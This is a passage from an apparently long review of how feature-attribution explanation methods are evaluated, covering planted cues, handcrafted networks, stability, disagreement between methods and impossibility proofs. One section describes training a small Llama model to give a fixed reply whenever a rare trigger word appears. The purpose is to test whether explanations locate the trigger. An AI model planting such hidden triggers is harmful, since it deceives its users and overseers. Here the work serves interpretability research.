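The same group also tested attention weights, which determine how much each word counts when a network combines a sentence into one representation. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Yet the articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention over 11 training runs, compared with their 7.9% share of the words. Anyone who read the attention weights as an explanation would have missed that the network relied on the articles alone.

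### Cues that nobody suspects

Unlike Zhou and colleagues, an engineer checking a new model usually does not know where the cue is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). In one experiment they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children before puberty and trained networks to estimate bone age. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays moved more than 85% of them into the pre-puberty class. They also trained normal networks, for which the figure was below 10%.

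They then showed images with the tag to both kinds of network and measured how closely each heatmap matched an ideal one that marked only the tag. A score of 1 is a perfect match. A high score for a normal network is a false alarm.

| Method | Bone age: network uses tag | Bone age: network ignores tag | Dog breeds: network uses tag | Dog breeds: network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
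| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. All four methods highlight the tag whether or not the network uses it. On dog breeds, plain gradients match the tag better for the network that does not use it than for the one that does. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it.

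When the researchers looked only at X-rays without the tag, as an engineer who didn't suspect a problem might, the heatmaps showed no clear sign of it. When the cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, the methods were unreliable even for someone who knew about the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. For the defective classifier, the median was 4 among people who saw no explanation. It was 3 among people who saw an explanation but had no warning about possible cues, so the explanations made them hesitate but did not lead them to reject it. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV reached a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept the user defines, so it can test for a cue such as a hospital tag only if someone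 has already thought of it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It compares explanations from models that rely on a cue with those from models that do not. This can show that explanations contain information about whether a model relies on the cue, but someone with a single suspect model has nothing to compare it with.

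### Networks built by hand

Researchers who plant a cue in the training data still cannot be certain how the network uses it, because that depends on training. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) removed this uncertainty in *XAI-Units* by setting the weights themselves. Each small network in their collection shows one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test in software checks one function. For most of these networks, a formula gives the correct attributions.

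One unit test covers conflicting features. Suppose a normal temperature lowers a patient's predicted risk by 3 points, but has no effect if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. For a patient with a normal temperature who took the drug, the two effects cancel and the output is 0. The correct attributions are −3 for the temperature and +3 for the drug. Gradient-based methods tend to assign 0 to both, because the cancellation switches off the unit both features act through. These zeros satisfy completeness but don't show that the features conflict.

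Another unit test covers interactions. Suppose each unit of salary adds 1 point to a young client's credit score and 3 to an older client's. For an older client with a salary of 1, the correct attribution under this test is 3 points to salary and 0 to age.

The table shows the mean squared distance from the answer key for the handcrafted networks and for ordinary networks trained on the same data. Lower values are better.

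| Method | Conflict, handcrafted | Conflict, trained | Interaction, handcrafted | Interaction, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |
| LIME (plain linear surrogate) | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |

On the handcrafted networks, Shapley value sampling does better than Integrated Gradients on conflicts and worse on interactions, partly because of how the answer keys divide credit. The key adds temperature before the drug in the conflict test, and age before salary in the interaction test. The Shapley value averages both orders, so even an exact calculation would give −1.5 and +1.5 in the first example, and 2 and 1 in the second. These answers count as wrong under the key, although they are correct if credit is averaged over both orders.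 A known correct answer therefore depends on the rule the test designer chooses for dividing credit.

Other differences are real errors. Sarpong and Commey note that Kernel SHAP and the exact Shapley calculation compute the same quantity, so Kernel SHAP's much larger error on conflicts must come from its estimation. The tests also exposed a fault in Captum, a popular software library. On one network, Captum's version of the DeepLIFT method gave large attributions to features that could not affect the output, with an average error of 62.9. The error was zero when Lee and colleagues applied DeepLIFT as its inventors had described it. Handcrafted networks are probably most useful for finding faults like this one, because a trained network would leave doubt about whether the software was at fault.

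### When an unrelated feature deserves weight

Work on suppressor variables also involves a disagreement about what the correct answer is. These are features that have no relation to the outcome but still improve the prediction. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age even in healthy people, so a good model subtracts the part that age explains.

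In the simplest version, blood pressure is $x_1 = z + \eta$, where *z* is the effect of the disease and $\eta$ is the effect of age, and the second feature is $x_2 = \eta$. The model

$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z + \eta - \eta = z$$

recovers the disease signal exactly, with weights of 1 and −1. If the disease adds 20 to a patient's blood pressure and age adds 15, the features are 35 and 15 and the output is 20. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value attribute 35 to blood pressure and −15 to age.

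Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, count the attribution to age as an error, because they call a feature important only if it is statistically related to the outcome. They worked out the formulas for a slightly more general case, in which the noise in the two features has correlation *c* and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. The best model then has weights in the ratio

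$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

If *c* is 0.8 and $s_1$ is three times $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the informative feature, so keeping only the top-ranked features would not remove it. Gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all involve the suppressor, and removal tests also identify it as important.

A few methods give it exactly zero. One of them, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the blood-pressure example the output is *z*, which is unrelated to age, so age gets zero. Wilming and colleagues say these methods succeed because they use the correlations in the data.

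Whether −15 is an error depends on whether the explanation is meant to describe the model or the patients. An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), distinguishes a feature's influence on the model from its statistical relation to the outcome. Changing the age but not the blood pressure would change the model's output, so a faithful explanation has to include age. A doctor who concluded that old age protects against the disease would be wrongly reading a statement about the model as a statement about patients.

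If age is a protected attribute, a method that reports zero would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses it, while one that reports −15 would mislead a medical researcher looking for signs of disease. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the researcher's standard. Its "false positives" are errors about the data, so removing them can make an explanation less faithful to the model.

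### Radiologists' outlines as the answer key

No formula gives the correct answer for real images, so researchers often compare explanations with people's judgement. Binder and colleagues describe localisation tests, which check whether the attribution is concentrated inside an outline of the relevant object. For a chest X-ray, a radiologist would draw the outline around the signs of disease.

Such a test would help a hospital that wants heatmaps to show doctors where a disease is. It is much weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a radiologist's outline marks the disease, not what the network used. Zhou and colleagues point out that people and models can reach the same answer from different evidence, so agreement with people supports only plausibility. In one of their examples, researchers had compared a cancer model's attributions with scientific knowledge, although an accurate model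 may rely on other signals.

Suppose a network detects pneumonia from a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray. A faithful heatmap would mark the tag and have no overlap with the radiologist's outline. A heatmap that always marked the lower lungs would score better, even though it didn't depend on the network at all. A low score could mean either that the heatmap is inaccurate or that the network used the wrong part of the image. The weight-scrambling check is more informative here because it tests whether the heatmap depends on what the network learned.

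### From small networks to large ones

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on handcrafted networks may not hold for real ones. On their conflict test, the error of Integrated Gradients was 0.175 on the handcrafted network and 0.060 on the trained one. They suspect that training spreads the cancellation over several units, so it no longer blocks the whole gradient. A method can therefore fail on a handcrafted network because of how that network was built, and do better on a trained one.

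Test results also depend on the network's architecture. Lee and colleagues trained two kinds of small image network to recognise shapes on backgrounds that carried no information about the answer. About 95% of the attribution fell on the shape for a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring pixels, compared with about 70% for a vision transformer, which can combine information from any parts of the image. Either the attribution methods work less well on transformers or the transformer used the background, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

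The largest model in the study was a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, which is small for a current language model. The researchers trained it to give one fixed reply whenever the rare word "Bumfuzzle" appeared in a prompt, so a faithful explanation of that reply should point to the word. In one version, aggressive training reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 50% to 8%. On this version, removing one word at a time scored a perfect 1.000, Shapley value sampling scored 0.669, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.040. On a more gently trained version, which kept its mathematical ability and more closely resembled a model in normal use, the methods ranked in the same order but scored only 0.078, 0.057 and −0.006.

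*AttributionLab* (2023) defends fully synthetic tests as a controlled setting for examining explanation methods before deployment. This use is reasonable, but a hospital would learn more from the test that Zhou and colleagues recommend. Its engineers would add a known cue, such as a watermark, to their own X-rays, train a network of the same design as the real one, and check whether their explanation method finds the cue. If the method misses a large watermark, they have good reason not to rely on it for the real network. Finding the watermark, however, wouldn't show that the method could also find a faint difference between two scanners.

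## Measurements of stability and agreement between explanations

Stability and agreement tests are a popular way to check how reliable explanations are because they work on ordinary trained networks, where the correct explanation is unknown. A tester can rerun the explanation method, alter the input slightly, retrain the model or switch to another method, and measure how much the explanation changes. Whether a change indicates a fault depends on what the tester altered.

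### How to measure a change

Write $g(x)$ for the attributions that a method gives for input $x$, and $N$ for a set of slightly altered inputs. The two most direct measures are

$$\text{average change}=\mathbb{E}_{x'\in N}\,\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2,\qquad \text{maximum change}=\max_{x'\in N}\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2,$$

where the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. In the loan example, suppose the applicant's savings rise from 1 to 1.1. Integrated Gradients then gives income 4.1 and savings 2.2 instead of 4 and 2, a distance of 0.22. Gradient times input goes from 5 and 3 to 5.2 and 3.3, a distance of 0.36.

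Many users read only the first few features on the list. For them, the more relevant measure is the top-*k* overlap, the share of features that two lists of length *k* have in common:

$$\frac{|T_k(x)\cap T_k(x')|}{k}.$$

Here $T_k(x)$ is the set of *k* features with the largest absolute attributions. Rank correlation compares the full ranking of features and ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

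Measures based on distance and measures based on ranking can lead to opposite conclusions about whether two explanations agree. If four attributions of 0.030, 0.029, 0.028 and 0.027 become 0.027, 0.028, 0.029 and 0.030, the Euclidean distance between the two explanations is less than 0.005, but the ranking is reversed.

### Running the same method again

An explanation method has one correct answer for a given model, input and baseline. If two runs with these unchanged give different answers, at least one of them is inaccurate.

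*Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) shows two LIME heatmaps of the same photograph that differ because LIME samples randomly. Gradients involve no sampling, so they come out the same every time.

SHAP usually involves sampling too. It fills in unknown features with values from a background sample of real records, often 100, and drawing a new sample changes the attributions. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe a loan refusal that the model predicted with high confidence. In one run, the top three reasons were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In a second run on the same model and applicant, they were savings, the checking account and credit history.

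To find out how common this is, they ran SHAP five times per person on four datasets and compared every pair of runs. Their baseline was a set of rankings partly shuffled at random. For one type of neural network, the top three features differed by more than this baseline in 24 to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. The distances between attributions almost never exceeded the corresponding baseline for size, so reporting only distances would have hidden this disagreement. The worst case was a credit dataset with 45,000 records, where even the top feature differed in 43% of comparisons.

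A larger background sample can help, but it requires more computation. With 100 background records, a single run over 9,000 people from that dataset took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

A remedy that needs less computation is to replace the random sample with a summary of the data made by K-Means, a procedure that groups similar records. This made the runs much more alike. Hwang and colleagues then compared the results with SHAP values computed from the full training data. For a decision tree on the large credit dataset, the top three features differed from this reference by more than the yardstick in 89% of comparisons with K-Means, but only 6% with random samples. The K-Means summary is a different baseline, so its explanations are not necessarily wrong. But random samples, though less consistent, would have given better explanations to a user who wanted comparisons with the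 lender's real customers.

### Changing the input slightly

By 2018, researchers such as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola were calling an explanation robust if small changes in the input did not alter it much. In 2019, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that an attacker could change an explanation greatly without changing the model's prediction. In a later example, Gan and colleagues added imperceptible noise to a picture of an abacus. The network still recognised the abacus, but the LRP heatmap was no longer related to it.

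Researchers commonly took such results as a weakness of the explanation methods. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that the model's own output may have changed as well, even if the predicted class did not. The loan example shows how much this matters. When savings rise from 1 to 1.1, the score rises by 0.3, and any method that satisfies completeness has to add 0.3 to its attributions in total. With two features, the smallest distance that allows this is

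$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{2}}\approx 0.21.$$

Integrated Gradients moved by 0.22, so a stability score would penalise it for a change that the model made almost unavoidable.

Kiourti and colleagues therefore count two inputs as similar only if the model also responds to them similarly. If $F_y$ is the model's raw score for the predicted class *y*, the inputs similar to $x$ are

$$S=\{x' : |F_y(x)-F_y(x')|\le\delta,\ \|x'-x\|_2\le\rho\}.$$

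Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average change in the attributions over altered inputs for which the model's output stays similar, and lower is better. Random noise is a poor way to find such inputs, because in one test, noise of at most 0.05 per pixel made the model misclassify about half of the altered copies. They instead trained a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one learns to produce images that the other cannot tell from real ones. Each original image needed its own generator.

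Kiourti and colleagues compared OSR with an older measure on well-trained and poorly trained versions of the same models. For small photographs, where the two versions were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate, the older measure ranked Integrated Gradients last on the well-trained model but fourth on the poorly trained one. For chest X-rays, guided backpropagation fell from third to last. OSR ranked the methods in the same order on both versions, which they take as a sign that it measures the explanation method rather than the model.

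The objection is sound, but the evidence for OSR is weaker. A method could really be more stable on one model than on another, and a good measure should then change its ranking. The formula favours small attributions, because dividing all of a method's attributions by ten improves its OSR tenfold without changing the relative importance of any feature. The limit on the output was also loose. The published examples allow the raw score to differ by 5, which can change the odds of the predicted class by a factor of almost 150. As printed, the formula for training the generator even pushes the score down towards this limit.

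Two inputs can also get the same output for different reasons. An applicant with an income of 2 and average savings scores 6, the same as the applicant at (1,1), but savings contribute nothing to the first applicant's score. The distance limit ρ excludes such extreme pairs, but the remaining pairs can still differ slightly in how much each feature contributes.

Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest faithfulness correlation in a removal test. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less robust but had higher faithfulness correlations. The researchers ask whether robustness and faithfulness conflict. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the image, which would make a heatmap steadier but a less accurate account of what the model did with the actual image. However, removal tests depend so much on their settings that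 this result alone cannot settle the question.

### Retraining the model

A retrained model may reach the same decisions in a different way, in which case a faithful explanation has to change. Hwang and colleagues separated this effect from the randomness in SHAP by varying one random seed for training and another for the explanation. On two datasets with fewer than 1,000 records, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. On two datasets with about 45,000 records, rerunning SHAP changed them more. Training runs probably differ less when there is more data.

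Changing the type of model has a larger effect on explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP values of models that made the same predictions, in 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. SHAP values agreed closely between models of the same type, but often not between tree-based and linear models. One reason is that a linear model cannot represent interactions between features. If an outcome depends on education multiplied by experience, a tree-based model can learn the product, but a linear model has to spread its effect over the separate features.

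Thackshanaramana calls this a lottery and imagines a defendant whom two models rate as high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age. "Same predictions" here means the same yes-or-no decisions. Two models can agree on those while computing quite different scores, so both explanations may be faithful. The defendant still has a grievance, because whoever chose the model also determined which reason the defendant can contest.

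*Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) reports even lower agreement among similarly accurate models of street scenes. It uses Kendall's W, which is 1 if all models rank the features identically and 0 if their rankings show no overall agreement. W averaged 0.32 for one family of models and 0.07 for another. Counting only correct predictions raised these averages to 0.40 and 0.14.

### Trying another method

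For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared when methods named different top features, ordered them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since they knew that the methods use different scales.

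Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on tables, text and images. Agreement ranged from almost complete to none:

| Data | Methods | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by region | LIME and Kernel SHAP | Rank correlation | 0.90 |
| Photographs, by pixel | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation | 0.001 |
| News text, top 11 words | Gradient and gradient times input | Top-*k* overlap | 0.61 |
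| News text, top 11 words | Most pairs | Same word at the same rank | Below 0.1 |

The overlap was higher for a network that predicted criminal risk from seven features, but there each list contained five of the seven. Two random lists of that size share at least three features, and 3.6 on average, so an overlap of about 70% is no better than chance.

Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with gradient times input, but the two pairs agreed little with each other. Only the second pair multiplies by the input, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only when both methods use the same baseline and treat missing features the same way.

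A more recent paper, *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), fits this view. It tested networks that work with linked database tables. On regression tasks, most methods agreed closely on which columns mattered, including two ways of estimating Shapley values and a method that removes one column at a time. The two Shapley estimates still differed on a few tasks. Both estimate the same quantity, so at least one must have been inaccurate on those tasks. This makes their disagreement more informative than one between gradients and SHAP, which measure different quantities.

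Practitioners have little basis for choosing between methods that disagree. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, mostly users of explanation methods, pairs of explanations for the criminal-risk network and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausibility over faithfulness. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race and thought this might be a sign of bias, which someone who dismissed the explanation as odd would have missed.

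The paper's summary reports that 86% of respondents either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements or did not know how to resolve them. This figure comes from only 14 people who had met the problem at work. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

### Whether reliable explanations are faithful ones

A method that returned the same attributions for everybody would be perfectly stable, so Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, add a second condition to rule it out. If *z* is an input together with the model's output, and *d′* and *d* measure how far apart two cases and their explanations are, a robust method must satisfy both

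$$d'(z_i,z_j)<\varepsilon \Rightarrow d(g(z_i),g(z_j))<\delta$$

and

$$d'(z_i,z_j)>\varepsilon' \Rightarrow d(g(z_i),g(z_j))>\delta'.$$

Schuster and Boge require an explanation method to give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different cases, with some exceptions allowed. The same requirement applies to similar and different models, so a method fails if its heatmap stays similar when a network's weights are scrambled. They compare methods with each other only after each one has passed.

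The case for treating agreement as evidence comes from the philosophy of science, where a result counts for more if several procedures with different weaknesses all produce it. Suppose three methods each name the wrong top feature in 30% of cases. All three are wrong together in 2.7% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 30% if a shared flaw makes them fail on the same cases.

Explanation methods often share flaws. LIME and Kernel SHAP both learn from copies of the input with features switched off, so unfamiliar inputs can mislead both. Their correlation of 0.90 on photographs is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. The four methods that highlighted an unused hospital tag all made the same error. The methods that Xie and Al-Moubayed tested agreed more with each other than with the steering results.

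A method can meet both conditions and still give badly wrong explanations. Reversing the sign of every attribution leaves the distances between explanations unchanged, so the reversed version of a method that passes will also pass, although it now marks every helpful feature as harmful. Comparing it with other methods would expose the reversal only if they did not have the same fault. Developers can also train a network to make explanation methods agree, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does, and agreement on such a network is weaker evidence that the explanations are right.

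Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not guarantee correctness. They offer no experiments and do not establish how often explanations that meet their criteria are right. Researchers could investigate this by planting cues and checking whether explanation methods find them more often when the methods agree with each other.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, go further and argue that robust explanations should lead to faithful ones. For them, a robust explanation stays steady under a little noise and also holds for inputs unlike the training data. Passing this much harder test would be better evidence of faithfulness. But they too argue without new experiments, and they call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient for acting on an explanation.

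In their example, a translation model has to choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor" in Spanish, and one of its units becomes active whenever it chooses the masculine form. In the training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The unit could stand for "doctor", which would suggest a biased model, or for "male", which would not. Repeating the test on sentences about male doctors can't settle the question, because both readings fit all of them. A sentence about a man who is not a doctor would distinguish the two readings, because the unit should respond to it only if it stands for "male".

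## Proofs that some requirements conflict

An experiment can show that existing explanation methods fail a test, but a better method might still pass it. A proof can rule this out if its assumptions hold. Each proof below constructs a model, or a pair of models, for which certain requirements cannot all hold. Only measurement can show how often real networks resemble these constructions.

### Attributions and the effect of a change

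An applicant who sees a positive attribution for income may conclude that more income would raise the score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this inference is unsafe for any method that is linear and, in the usual sense, complete. A method is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions of each feature, it gives each feature the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

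With a single feature, completeness alone fixes the attribution, which must equal the output minus the output at the baseline. Take a baseline of 0 and two models,

$$f(x)=x \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x)=3x-2x^2.$$

Both *f* and *g* give 0 at the baseline and 1 at *x* = 1, so both attributions at *x* = 1 are 1. But the slope there is 1 for *f* and −1 for *g*. If *x* rises to 1.1, the output of *f* rises to 1.1 and the output of *g* falls to 0.88. Someone who knows only the attribution cannot tell whether the output will rise or fall.

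An attribution of zero also doesn't show that a feature has no effect. The model $x-x^2$ outputs 0 at both *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, so the attribution at *x* = 1 relative to a baseline of 0 is zero, even though increasing *x* from 1 lowers the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. This conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from the Shapley values.

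Two models can also behave identically near an input but get different attributions. Suppose a third model equals *x* when *x* ≥ 0.5 and 5*x* − 2 when *x* < 0.5. It matches *f* near *x* = 1 but outputs −2 at the baseline, so its attribution is 3.

The general proof uses the same method. For any chosen behaviour near the input, the model can be changed farther from the input so that its output at the baseline produces the desired attribution. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. The proof assumes that the feature can vary in an interval around its current value, that the baseline includes values outside this interval, and that the type of model can represent the changed function. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet the last condition.

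To state the result, let $\mathcal F_0$ contain all models with one behaviour near the input, such as rising, and $\mathcal F_1$ all models with another, such as falling. Let $h(\phi)$ be the probability that a user who sees the attribution $\phi$ concludes that the model is in $\mathcal F_1$. Then, for every rule *h*,

$$\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_1} h(\phi(f)) \;\le\; \sup_{f\in\mathcal F_0} h(\phi(f)).$$

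The left side is the guaranteed rate of correct detections, and the right side is the worst-case rate of false alarms. Tossing a coin instead of using the attribution would make both rates 50%, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

This worst-case guarantee does not show that SHAP usually misleads. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the average case. They state that for the models $ax^n-x$, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution, the attribution and the slope at *x* = 1 have different signs in more than a quarter of cases. This holds for baselines that average zero, but with *n* = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, which their conditions allow, the signs differ in only about 2% of cases.

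Their experiments are better evidence about trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether attributions predicted which direction would raise the output, and which features had a large effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. No method did much better on images, but each feature there was a single pixel, which seldom matters much by itself.

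The theorem covers even very small changes. A gradient correctly describes the effect of such changes, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still fail to, because they also depend on how the model behaves at a baseline that may be far away. The theorem does not apply to linear models. In both models, the attribution of 1 is the correct difference from the baseline, and it is a mistake only to use it to answer a different question.

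Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model. For example, an applicant can find out whether a slightly higher income would help by running the model with that income. Harder questions take more runs. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the input. About 20,000 runs would then detect more than 90% of the models whose output can move that much, without any false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, which is a serious obstacle for an outside auditor with limited queries.

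### Recourse that changes smoothly

A person rejected by a model wants to know which change would help (recourse). Many researchers also want similar people to get similar explanations (robustness). Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no attribution method can meet both requirements for every model.

Suppose a person with features *x* can move by a distance of at most δ, and let $T(x)$ be the set of points within reach that give a good enough outcome. An attribution is recourse sensitive if, whenever $T(x)$ is not empty,

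$$\phi(x)=\alpha\,(y-x)\quad\text{for some }\alpha>0\text{ and some }y\in T(x).$$

This is a weak requirement because only the direction of the attribution matters, any successful direction satisfies it, and the attribution may be anything when no change within reach would help. The second requirement is that the attribution be continuous, so that it never jumps when *x* changes slightly.

One of the paper's examples is a website that rejects a profile picture if the person does not stand out from the background. In a simplified version, let *x* be the person's brightness minus the background's. The website accepts the picture if $x^2\ge 1$, and the user can change *x* by at most 1.

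At *x* = 0.1, the user can reach 1 but not −1, so the attribution must be positive, meaning "make the person brighter". At *x* = −0.1, it must be negative. By the same reasoning, it must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1 and negative everywhere between −1 and 0. A continuous attribution must therefore equal 0 at *x* = 0. But the user can reach both 1 and −1 from there, so a recourse-sensitive attribution must be either positive or negative, not 0.

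Existing methods fail one requirement or the other in this example. The gradient of $x^2$ is 2*x*, which changes smoothly but is zero at *x* = 0, so it gives no usable advice there. SmoothGrad with symmetric noise gives the same result. A counterfactual explanation based on the nearest acceptable picture always gives usable advice, but the recommended change jumps from −0.99 to 0.99 as *x* goes from −0.01 to 0.01.

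The general theorem needs only three weak conditions. First, the benefit to the person must depend only on the model's outputs before and after the change. Second, some change in output must provide enough benefit, and an unchanged output must not. Third, the person must be able to move freely along a line segment longer than δ. Whenever these conditions hold, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can meet both requirements.

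A method can still meet both requirements for many models. A linear model has the same direction of improvement for everybody, so one explanation works for all. Both requirements can also be met in the picture example if the user can change *x* by at most 0.9. People near 0 then cannot succeed, so their attribution may be anything, and 2*x* meets both requirements. The theorem gives no estimate of how many people are near a jump. The example has only one jump, and the opposite advice on its two sides is correct. A method that removed the jump would leave some people without usable advice.

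Fokkema and colleagues suggest letting a method return a set of explanations instead of one. At 0, the set would contain both "brighter" and "darker", so nobody near the border would get advice that was missing at 0. However, some people would get a longer explanation and have to choose between the options.

### Rankings that survive retraining

The proof in *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, preprint, May 2026) concerns changes in the model instead of the input. Suppose income and savings are equal for everyone in a lender's records. One training run could produce the model 3*a* + *b* and the next *a* + 3*b*, where *a* is income and *b* is savings. Each customer gets the same score from both models. But for an applicant with *a* = *b* = 1, the attributions to income and savings are 3 and 1 under the first model and 1 and 3 under the second.

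Now suppose the lender wants one ranking of features that meets three conditions. It must be faithful, meaning that it never places one feature above another when the model gives more credit to the second. It must be stable, meaning that the same ranking applies after every retraining. And it must be total, meaning that it decides every pair and allows no ties. (Caraker and colleagues call a total ranking "complete", which has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.)

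The only assumption is that, for two features *j* and *k*, some equally good models *f* and *f′* rank them in opposite orders. The proof takes four lines:

1. Let *f* give more credit to *j*, and *f′* more credit to *k*.
2. A total ranking places one of them higher, say *j*.
3. A stable ranking also places *j* higher for *f′*.
4. But *f′* gives more credit to *k*, so the ranking is not faithful to *f′*.

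If the ranking places *k* higher, it fails for *f* in the same way.

The paper defines faithfulness more strictly, requiring the ranking to place *j* above *k* whenever the model does. A stable ranking would then have to place each feature above the other, which is impossible even with ties. Allowing ties resolves the conflict only under the looser definition used here.

Correlation makes the assumption likely. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a good model produces an equally good model with the opposite ranking. When training is equally likely to produce either model, any fixed ranking of the two features is wrong for half of the models. Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. This confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit a particular lender's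 data.

The theorem is about retraining, so it does not make the explanation of one fixed, deployed model random. A lender that has deployed 3*a* + *b* can rank income above savings for the applicant at (1,1), and an exact calculation will give the same ranking every time. If repeated runs on that model disagree, the cause is random sampling in the explanation method, which the previous section discussed.

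### When an audit becomes a coin flip

Caraker and colleagues apply the theorem to discrimination audits. Suppose postcode is a proxy for ethnicity, and an auditor flags a model if postcode ranks above income. A corollary is that if postcode and income are strongly correlated and similarly important, an audit of one trained model flags postcode with a probability of about one half. Audits of two separately trained models would then reach opposite conclusions about half the time.

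The stated condition is too loose to support this conclusion. When an audit covers a single model, the condition allows the average difference in importance between two features to be almost twice the standard deviation of that difference across training runs. If the average is one standard deviation and the difference is normally distributed, the more important feature ranks higher in about 84% of runs, and two audits disagree only 27% of the time. The figure of one half holds only if the two features are almost equally important on average.

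The result also depends on what the auditor asks. The order of the features differs between the models 3*a* + *b* and *a* + 3*b*, but both models use both features, so an auditor who asks whether the postcode affects decisions at all could reach the same answer for both. If the auditor's job is to judge the deployed model, the feature rankings in models that the lender never used are irrelevant.

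The paper's main example is income and debt-to-income ratio. The introduction says that retraining can reverse their order of importance about half the time, which would change the main reason a lender gives for refusing a loan. Reversals were rarer in the experiments. In synthetic credit data where the two features had a correlation of 0.99, their order flipped 8% of the time across 25 models. Income and credit score never changed places, despite a correlation of 0.98, because one was clearly more important. On 32,581 loans from Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

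Reversals were far more common in a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. The main reason for rejection changed for 43% of rejected applicants depending on which of 25 models the researchers queried. High correlation therefore makes a ranking unreliable only when the features also have similar importance, which a lender can check by retraining the model a few times.

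### How often rankings flip

To estimate how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 models on each with XGBoost, which builds a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about the order of the two. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

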